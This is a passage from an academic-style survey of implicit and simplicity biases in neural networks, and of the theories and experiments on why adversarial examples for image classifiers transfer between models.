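Because the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, the direction of w converges to that of ŵ, the maximum-margin solution. Its boundary lies as far as possible, in L2 distance, from the nearest training example. A support vector machine finds the same boundary by explicitly maximizing this distance.

This is because each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−w·xₙ). As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary contribute exponentially more than the rest, until they alone determine the direction of w.

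Two positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 2) show how slow this is. Here ŵ is (1, ½), so the ratio w₂/w₁ should approach ½. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, gradient descent gives w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t), where t is now elapsed training time. The ratio starts near 2, falls to 0.65 at t = 100, and is still 0.55 at t = 1,000,000, when the loss is about a millionth. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

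The starting point does not affect the final direction, so two linear classifiers trained this way on the same separable data end up with the same boundary and the same adversarial examples. The boundary does depend on the algorithm and the loss. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximizes the margin relative to the L1 norm of the weights, which is equivalent to maximizing the L∞ distance to the nearest example. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias. With squared error, gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this result as the counterpart of the margin theorem.

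Deep networks are harder to analyse. *Position* (2026) describes an extension by Lyu and Li (2020) to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also saw margins keep growing on MNIST and CIFAR after the training error reached zero. However, they measured the margin relative to the size of the weights, so its growth does not directly show how much an attacker must change an image to get it misclassified.

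### Why random weights already favour simple functions

Networks have a bias even before training. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how often random parameter settings produce each function in a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions, nearly all of which the network can express. In a sample of ten billion settings, some functions recurred many times, whereas if all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly be no repeats. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the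 most common function has a probability of about 1% and the probabilities span an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because the rarest functions are too improbable to be sampled.

The common functions were all simple, as a bound from information theory predicts:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random parameters give the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network. The bound holds because likely functions can be given short descriptions. A code built for these probabilities needs only about ten bits to identify a function that turns up once in a thousand draws. Since the code follows from a short description of the network, the function has a short description too. A complex function therefore cannot be common, although a simple one can be rare. The sampling experiment, not the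 bound, shows that some functions are more likely than others.

A preference for simple functions may be too weak to matter, because complex functions are so much more numerous. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. It also reports that the probability of getting any particular one from random weights falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. If the bias were slightly weaker, and the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

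Mingard and colleagues then varied the bias, which earlier work had mostly been unable to do. In networks with the tanh activation function, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 binary inputs and tested them on the rest. At the widest range, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex ones dominated and the networks generalized much worse on simple targets. Wider initial weights also raised test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every network reached zero training error, but wider initial weights also change the path of gradient descent, so the experiment does not isolate the bias perfectly.

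*Neural Redshift*, by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, predates the paper on tabular data and traces the bias to particular components. The researchers gave networks random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Networks with ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, produced simple functions at any depth and any size of weights. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, both lowered complexity. Adding units to each layer made no difference.

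They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless at generalizing. In GPT-2, a transformer language model, replacing the activation function also changed how strongly the untrained network favoured simple sequences.

### Several meanings of "simple"

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first. Frequency here describes how quickly the output goes up and down as the input changes, not how fine the detail in an image is. If the target is a slow wave with a fast ripple on it, the network fits the wave before the ripple.

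Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest patterns that predict the label. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside handwritten digits, so that either the colour or the digit predicted the label. Networks that computed simple functions when their weights were random relied on the colour after training. Many researchers also use "simplicity bias" for the preference of untrained networks for simple functions, although that preference is only one possible cause of the behaviour after training.

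Studies measure simplicity by low frequency, low polynomial order, short compressed length or insensitivity to small input changes. These measures usually agree for random networks, but they can disagree. The sequence 010101… is simple by compressed length because it compresses to almost nothing, but complex by frequency because it has the highest frequency possible. ReLU networks have trouble with functions that are compressible but high in frequency. Teney and colleagues trained one to perfect training accuracy on sums in modular (clock-like) arithmetic, and it failed on new sums when the target had a high frequency. Networks with other activations succeeded after some tuning.

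Sensitivity has a different weakness in that it cannot distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs, as Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) show in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They instead compare a model's sensitivity to coarse image detail with its sensitivity to fine detail. When they smoothed the activations of a ResNet-50, the ratio between the two sensitivities rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older sensitivity measure stayed at about 0.31. Their measure concerns the detail in images, so it does not directly test spectral bias.

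### Initial weights as a bias

Training usually starts from random weights, but it can start from weights that already suit a kind of task. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained 430 models of four types to see whether good starting weights could make up for an unsuitable architecture. They used meta-learning to find these weights. Each round takes one gradient step on a small task from the current initial weights, measures the error on further examples of that task, and then adjusts the initial weights so that one step from them leads to a lower error.

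One task was to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each. The table gives accuracy in percent on new alphabets. The LSTM is a network that reads its input in sequence.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, one step | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |
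| Fully connected | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |

The gap between the convolutional network and the transformer shrank from 62 points to 5, but widened again when the practice tasks covered a narrower range. Architecture seems to matter most where earlier data are least relevant. In another test, models trained on practice tasks in arithmetic with moduli from 1 to 20 failed badly on moduli from 21 to 40, often doing worse than models with random starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues' method also learned a step size for each weight, so the improvement does not come from the initial weights alone. The learned bias also comes from data, in this case thousands of related tasks.

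### Gradient descent or architecture

Gradient descent and the parameter-function map could each explain why networks generalize, and researchers disagree about which matters more. One way to separate their effects is to fit networks to the data without using gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that networks found by several gradient-free methods generalized about as well as those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which updates the weights after each batch of examples. In the simplest method, they drew random weights until a network got every training example right.

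This result supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more space than those that do not. Almost any search would then find a good one. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how likely SGD and random sampling are to reach a given function when both fit the training data. The two probabilities correlated closely for a range of standard networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes experiments that added wrongly labelled examples to force networks into solutions that generalize badly. Those solutions occupied much smaller volumes.

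Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a larger role for SGD. Widening networks trained with SGD improved their generalization, and they attributed this to SGD because randomly drawn networks did not improve with width. Adding layers made both kinds of network generalize worse, which they attributed to the architecture. They also found that SGD did better overall than random drawing, and attributed Chiang and colleagues' different result to the initialization and the scaling of the loss. However, they trained on at most 32 examples, because random drawing takes far too long with more.

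Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples by estimating the volumes instead of drawing random networks until one fit the data. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1. A random walk flipped a few weights at a time and increasingly avoided combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. How strongly it had to avoid each combination to even out the visits shows how many networks have that combination. For their basic architecture, the table compares the test accuracy of the typical network that fits all the training data with that of networks trained by gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

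| Training images | MNIST, typical | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, typical | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical well-fitting networks often matched or beat carefully optimized ones. But gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as accuracy rises. With 30 training images, the typical network makes 1.7 times as many errors on MNIST as the trained one, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The gaps are therefore weaker evidence for a shift toward architecture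 than they appear, and 600 images is still a small training set.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalize at all from why some generalize better than others. Architecture explains most of why they generalize at all. The typical network that fits 600 MNIST images gets 75% of new digits right, compared with 10% for guessing, and gradient descent adds 13.5 points. Teney and colleagues note that Chiang and colleagues' result holds with a different loss function but not in the network built to have no frequency preference. The good solutions have large volumes because of how the architecture turns weights into functions.

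### Biases that most networks share

Nearly all current networks learn by some form of gradient descent, and most classifiers use a loss that roughly fits the margin theorem or its extension to deep networks. Most also combine ReLU or a close relative with residual connections and normalization. They therefore tend to develop large margins, learn low frequencies first and be biased towards simple functions before training. Convolutional networks and vision transformers also share weights across positions.

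Unlike transformers, convolutional networks have locality built in. Attention lets a transformer choose its connections according to the image. Transformers are also usually trained with Adam or one of its variants, while many convolutional networks use plain SGD. Initial weights vary between models too, because many networks now start from weights that someone else trained on a larger dataset.

Networks that share a bias can also differ in its strength. Chang and colleagues measured CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and found that the ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. The two ResNets, which are convolutional networks of the same design, differed by a factor of about 2.8, while the transformer and ResNet-50 differed by a factor of 2. Networks can also prefer different functions that are equally simple. Teney and colleagues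 plotted the functions of random networks as images and found that each activation function produced its own kind of pattern, but none of their complexity measures captured the difference.

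## The view that models share a bias toward simple functions

Separately trained networks that all favour simple functions may learn much the same function, in which case a perturbation that fools one would also fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the first detailed version of this explanation, in which neural networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Later researchers kept the idea of a shared simple function but defined "simple" differently. Some proved that gradient descent leads small networks to functions that are easy to attack, even when functions that are harder to attack exist.

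### The linear hypothesis

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score, w·x + b, and picks a class by the score's sign. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, a perturbation that changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose each input can change by at most 8/255 and every weight is either +m or −m. A perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights shifts the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the shifts cancel, so the noise typically changes the score by only √3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 1.7m.

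Two models can share an adversarial direction without being much alike. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size as the first model's, but only 60% of them match in sign. Two unrelated models would match on half. The matching weights shift the second model's score by about 58m and the others shift it back by about 39m, which leaves about 19m, or eleven times the effect of noise. In general, if a share p of the signs match, the shift is (2p − 1)εmn, which is (2p − 1)√n times the typical effect of noise. For a 224 by 224 colour image with 60% of the signs matching, that ratio is 78.

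Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are nearly linear in practice. Engineers chose ReLU and similar units because nearly linear behaviour makes networks easier to train. Even networks with curved activation functions usually operate in the range where the curve is almost straight. The researchers tested this on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. They shifted an MNIST image by increasing amounts, ε, along the sign of the gradient and recorded the network's score for each digit. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε.

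This result counts against an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals. There would be no reason to expect two networks to share such pockets, but they could easily share a broad region on one side of the data, since a perturbation only has to point roughly the right way and go far enough. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that models share this direction because an algorithm that generalizes must learn similar weights from different samples of the same data, so the directions in which the models are vulnerable should be similar too.

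Their main test compared the wrong answers that different models give. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that difference comes from the models' different error rates. When both models in a pair were wrong, the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's digit 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

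Errors are probably far from evenly spread over the nine wrong digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a maxout network, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5 and none were 8. Two models that predict the same digit too often will often agree even if their boundaries are not similar. The RBF network's 54.3% agreement is therefore a better baseline than the 11% expected from two unrelated models with evenly spread errors, and the softmax classifier exceeds it by 30 points. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the RBF network was partly linear, since it matched the softmax classifier's errors 53.6% of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain every shared mistake.

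They also trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and averaged their outputs. Adversarial examples made on one network fooled this ensemble 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for examples made on all twelve. The quirks of individual networks evidently mattered little, although the allowed change to each pixel was large, at a quarter of the range from black to white.

### Directions that correct classifiers must share

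Linear classifiers that correctly label every example in the same training set share an adversarial direction, meaning one in which moving an input far enough changes the classifier's answer. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that the weights w* of the maximum-margin classifier give a direction that works for all of them.

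The proof is short. The maximum-margin weights are a sum over the training examples,

w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of xᵢ. For any other linear classifier with weights w and offset b, it follows that

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)

The offset adds nothing because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. If the classifier classifies every training example correctly, no term on the right is negative and at least one is positive, so w·w* is positive. Moving any positive example in the direction −w* therefore lowers its score, and moving it far enough makes the classifier label it negative.

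The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifiers were trained, so the only bias they must share is the restriction to flat boundaries. Charles and colleagues extended it to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples from one distribution. If each classifies most of its own sample correctly with high confidence, then with high probability a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on most points in the two samples.

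The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no negative output weights. The inputs that such a network labels negative form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving any of these inputs far enough in the direction from a negative training example to a positive one will change the network's answer, and this holds for every such network that classifies both examples correctly.

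The weakness of these theorems is that they don't limit how far an input can move. A handwritten 3 that moves far enough toward a 7 becomes a 7, and a classifier that then changes its answer has made no mistake. The theorems show that models share directions, but a shared direction yields adversarial examples only if the decision boundary is close to the input.

Charles and colleagues also trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Adversarial examples made on the networks fooled other networks and, to a lesser extent, the linear models. Examples made on the linear models fooled other linear models, but fooled the networks only slightly more than random noise did. This is some evidence against the linear hypothesis, because if a network resembles a linear classifier, an attack on that classifier should also work on the network. Goodfellow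 and colleagues' agreement test covered only transfer from the network to the linear model, which Charles and colleagues also found. Charles and colleagues suggest that examples transfer more easily to models with simpler boundaries.

### Why linearity alone explains too little

The aligned shift of 96m changes the answer only if the original score is smaller than that. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score is also a sum over n inputs, so it too can grow with n. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16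 per pixel in both cases. A large number of inputs explains why an aligned perturbation has more effect than noise, but not why a tiny one is enough to change the answer.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem in 10,000 dimensions that has no adversarial examples. In each image the left half was noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier gave the left half no weight and weighted the right half evenly. Changing its answer meant turning the right half from black through grey toward white, which a person would also see as a change of class. Even on MNIST, the perturbations that fool linear classifiers are easy to see and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise.

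Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to tilted decision boundaries. Suppose two classes have the values +1 and −1 on one feature, and a second feature is always zero in the data. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) classifies every example correctly, and each example is a distance of 1 from the boundary. The weights (1, 10) give the examples the same scores as before, because the second feature is zero, but the boundary is now only about 0.1 away. An attacker can cross it by changing mostly the second feature. Real data varies very little in some directions, so a classifier can tilt along them with almost no loss of accuracy. Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularization let linear classifiers tilt to fit their training data more closely, while strong regularization kept them near a boundary halfway between the class averages.

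Tilting explains how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile, but it does not by itself explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two models that tilt to fit chance patterns in different training samples should tilt in different directions. Something else must make them tilt the same way for one perturbation to fool both.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) raise another problem for the linear account. Gradient descent leads a linear classifier to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the training examples. Models with that bias should resist perturbations, but real networks do not.

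One reply is that "as far as possible" applies only to flat boundaries, and a bent boundary can sometimes lie much further from the data. Networks can learn bent boundaries, so one that learns a nearly flat boundary may be far more fragile than necessary, and other networks with the same tendency may be fragile in the same direction. The stronger versions of the shared-bias view depend on this possibility.

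### Reliance on the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. In their basic linear feature, positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative ones from −1 to −0.1, so one threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. The linear feature is therefore simpler than a 5-slab, and a 5-slab is simpler than a 7-slab.

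One dataset had a linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The researchers rotated the data at random so that no feature lined up with a single input. They then trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and tested which features the networks used by shuffling feature values among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature left the networks unable to tell the classes apart, but they still ranked every positive example above every negative one when all 49 slab features were shuffled. One wide network ignored the slabs even when there were 249 of them. Once the researchers removed the linear feature, networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

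Another dataset joined each MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each image in one class combined a zero with a car, and each image in the other combined a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, relied only on the digit, although the photographs were almost as predictive. GoogLeNet told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also studied a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many irrelevant inputs. They proved that after training, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The weights on the slab feature barely move from their starting values. This holds even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller gap than the slab feature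 does.

This reliance makes the networks fragile. To fool a classifier that averaged the evidence from all d features, an attacker would have to change a large share of them, and the L2 length of the change would grow with √d. When a network uses only one feature, the attacker needs to change only that feature, so the length of the change does not grow with d. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations for their networks and measured what share of the L2 budget went to the simplest feature. The table gives these shares in percent.

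| Dataset | Simplest feature | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, many 5-slabs | the linear feature | 99.6 |
| One 5-slab, many 7-slabs | the 5-slab | 99.9 |
| Digit joined to photograph | the digit | 99.3 |

They argue that this bias explains why adversarial examples transfer. If different architectures all rely on the same simplest feature, an attack on that feature will work on all of them. On the two slab datasets, the fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had essentially the same universal perturbation. These architectures have little structure in common, and the other features would have supported equally accurate classifiers with different weaknesses. This is the clearest case in which a shared bias, and not only shared data, gives models the same weakness.

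It is also an artificial case, because the datasets contain a single simplest feature by design. In photographs of animals, many features with no clear ranking partly predict the label, and two networks could rely on different ones. In a slightly more realistic experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while every 7-slab feature still predicted the label perfectly. Networks still relied only on the noisy feature and reached a test accuracy between 94% and 95%.

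In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer uses only the linearly separable feature on a much broader class of data. The proof requires the features to be independent of one another within each class, and exactly one of them to separate the classes linearly by a wide enough gap. There can be any number of other features, with almost any distribution.

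They also tested real images, including Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) and photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. For each trained network, they looked for a small set of input directions that determined its output. They then combined one input's components along those directions with another input's components along all the rest, and the network's output stayed close to its output for the first input. A new network trained only on the remaining directions was also accurate, so the first network had neglected useful features.

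These results make it less likely that exclusive reliance on a few features is an artefact of slab data. They are weaker evidence for transfer, because two networks share a weakness only if they rely on the same few directions, and the second network's success shows that an accurate alternative was available. Morwani and colleagues used such alternatives to build combinations of networks that resisted random noise better.

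### Proofs that training misses more robust networks

Several theorems compare the network that training finds with a better one that the same architecture could express. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the difference with a simple example. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, each with 10,000 inputs. Example i has the value 100 at input i and zero everywhere else, and half the examples are positive. Two networks each have one hidden unit per example, and each outputs the sum of the units for positive examples minus the sum of those for negative ones.

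- In network A, unit i computes ReLU(0.02xᵢ − 1).
- In network B, unit i computes ReLU(0.01xᵢ).

Both networks output +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one. Network B does so with smaller weights, so it has a larger margin relative to the size of its weights, which is the kind of margin gradient descent tends to increase. In network A, a unit stays off until its input reaches 50, so changing the answer requires a perturbation of L2 length 50. In network B, every idle unit is exactly at its threshold. Starting from a positive example, an attacker can raise the 5,000 inputs that belong to negative examples by 0.04 each. Their units then output 0.0004 each, which subtracts a total of 2 from the network's output and changes it from +1 to −1. This perturbation has an L2 length of only about 2.8.

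The attack on network B adds up thousands of tiny effects, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The example also counters the maximum-margin objection for networks with a hidden layer, because gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the weights, and this can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the data.

Vardi and colleagues proved that training leads to fragile networks under certain conditions. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains on two classes, with a logistic or exponential loss and infinitely small steps, until its loss is low. The inputs all have length √d, are nearly at right angles to one another, and are few in number (at most about √d if they are random). Under these conditions, one perturbation, added to negative examples and subtracted from positive ones, changes the network's answer on every training example. If the classes are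 roughly balanced, the perturbation's length is at most of order √(d/m) for m examples. Another network of the same kind resists every perturbation shorter than a fixed fraction of √d.

The perturbation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the positive training examples minus the sum of the negative ones. At the end of training, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, with positive coefficients for the class the unit supports and negative coefficients for the other class. Moving a positive input in the direction opposite to Σ yᵢxᵢ therefore reduces the input to every unit that supports the positive class and increases it for every unit that opposes that class.

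This argument explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as well as why networks are fragile. The direction of the perturbation depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works on every network this kind of training can produce, whatever its width or starting weights. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units and found that this had almost no effect on the perturbation needed. The result also held with up to d¹·⁵ examples, far more than the theorem allows. However, the theorem covers only training examples, while most adversarial attacks start from new images.

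*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed that limitation. Its data form k clusters in d dimensions, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and each class has a substantial share of the clusters. The training set can be large, as long as it covers every cluster. Under the same kind of training, the resulting network classifies new examples well. But a single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) changes its classification of nearly all of them, even though a network with one hidden unit per cluster would withstand any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

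A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Let its weights be (1/d) Σ yⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ is the cluster's label. If the centres are exactly at right angles, each one scores +1 or −1. The weights have length √(k/d), so the boundary is √(d/k) from each centre. If the classes are balanced, no flat boundary that separates the classes can be further from all the centres. With 1,000 clusters, this distance is only about a thirtieth of a centre's distance from the origin. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained network, though nonlinear, is also sensitive to all k cluster directions at once. The network with one unit per cluster is sensitive to only one of them near each example.

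Here the perturbation depends on the distribution, not on the training sample. The same perturbation therefore fools two networks trained on separate samples, which matches the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw between networks trained on different halves of MNIST. Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with a nearest-neighbour classifier on tight clusters. Both classify new examples correctly, but changing the nearest-neighbour classifier's answer takes a larger perturbation, of order √d. Since both use the same data, the network's extra fragility in this setting must come from the learner's bias.

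Both theorems describe where training ends up if it runs forever, and convergence can be very slow. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, instead studied gradient descent over a finite time. They assumed that the cluster centres are exactly at right angles, that the network starts from small random weights, and that the output weights stay fixed. Under these conditions, each hidden unit's weights approach an average of cluster centres, weighted nearly equally. This settled a conjecture by Min and Vidal (2024). The network again fails under perturbations of order √(d/k), because one perturbation can act on all the averaged features at once.

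Li and colleagues proved that more detailed labels remove the weakness. When the network is trained to predict the cluster and not only the class, its hidden units separate the clusters. Merging the cluster predictions back into two classes then gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found averaged features, and finer labels improved robustness. At least in this model, the bias of gradient descent causes fragility only when the labels are coarse.

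Shah and colleagues' networks are fragile because they use one feature and neglect many others, while Li and colleagues' networks use all the features but mix them together. Both kinds of network are close to linear, even though a nonlinear decision boundary would withstand larger perturbations. This makes Goodfellow and colleagues' central claim more plausible, but for a narrower class of networks and data than they had in mind.

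The theorems still explain fragility better than they explain transfer in practice. They prove transfer only between two-layer ReLU networks, so they don't explain why an adversarial example would transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer or a decision tree. They also cover only two classes, which leaves one possible wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted transfer can't be distinguished. Their bounds contain unspecified constants, so we can't check them against a perturbation size such as 8/255.

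The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for ImageNet networks only partly fit the theorems. A perturbation built for one network changed only some of another network's answers, whereas a theorem of this kind would predict that it changes nearly all of them. A single network could also have several very different perturbations. The theorems guarantee one shared direction and allow others, but they don't explain why the others exist or why some of them should transfer.

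### An experiment that varies the bias

If a bias toward simple functions causes transfer, changing the strength of that bias should change the transfer rate. Chang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the image networks from two CLIP models, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They replaced each ReLU with a smoothed version controlled by a number β. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and lower values give a smoother function. After training each network further on CIFAR-10, they used that network to make 5,000 adversarial examples and tested them on the other network, which always kept its ordinary ReLUs.

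The table shows the results for PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. The bias columns give the source model's ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity, which is higher when the simplicity bias is stronger. The accuracy columns give the receiving model's accuracy in percent, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

| β of source | Bias of ResNet-50 source | Accuracy of ResNet-101 | Bias of ResNet-101 source | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
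|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 55.30 | 0.57 | 53.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 54.80 | 0.64 | 54.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 54.36 | 0.58 | 52.95 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 53.54 | 0.85 | 52.75 |

In both directions, the source with the strongest bias gave the most transfer. The same was true of the one-step sign attack, where accuracy fell from 61.87% to 60.61% for ResNet-101 and from 55.87% to 54.99% for ResNet-50. But the effects are small. Raising ResNet-50's bias by half lowered ResNet-101's accuracy under PGD by 1.76 points, when the attack had already lowered it by about 42. Each accuracy also has a standard error of about 0.7 points from sampling alone, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

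With ResNet-101 as the source, transfer did not consistently follow the measured bias. At β = 0.9, transfer fell slightly although the measured bias had risen. Chang and colleagues suggest that the source model had become more robust, which can make its adversarial examples less effective against other models. At β = 0.8, transfer rose although the measured bias had hardly changed. They think numerical instability in the measurement may explain this.

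Smoothing also affects more than the simplicity bias. As β went from 1.0 to 0.7, ResNet-50's accuracy under direct PGD attack fell from 41.21% to 26.59%, so attacks on the smoothed source model succeeded more often. Smoother activations may also give the attacker more useful gradients. Either effect could increase transfer even if the two networks' biases had no influence on it.

Smoothing ResNet-50 widened the gap between its bias and ResNet-101's from about 1.0 to about 1.8, but transfer increased. If transfer depended on how closely the strengths of the two biases matched, it should have decreased. The result fits better with the idea that a simpler source model relies mainly on patterns that most networks use, while a more complex one also relies on patterns of its own.

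## The view that models share brittle patterns in the data

The patterns that most networks use may come from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label well, even on new images. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, whether or not a person would notice it. An attacker who reverses such a pattern changes the network's answer without visibly changing the picture. If a second network has learned the same pattern, the altered image fools it too.

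### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data distribution. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who picks the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each image:

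E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can make the second average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

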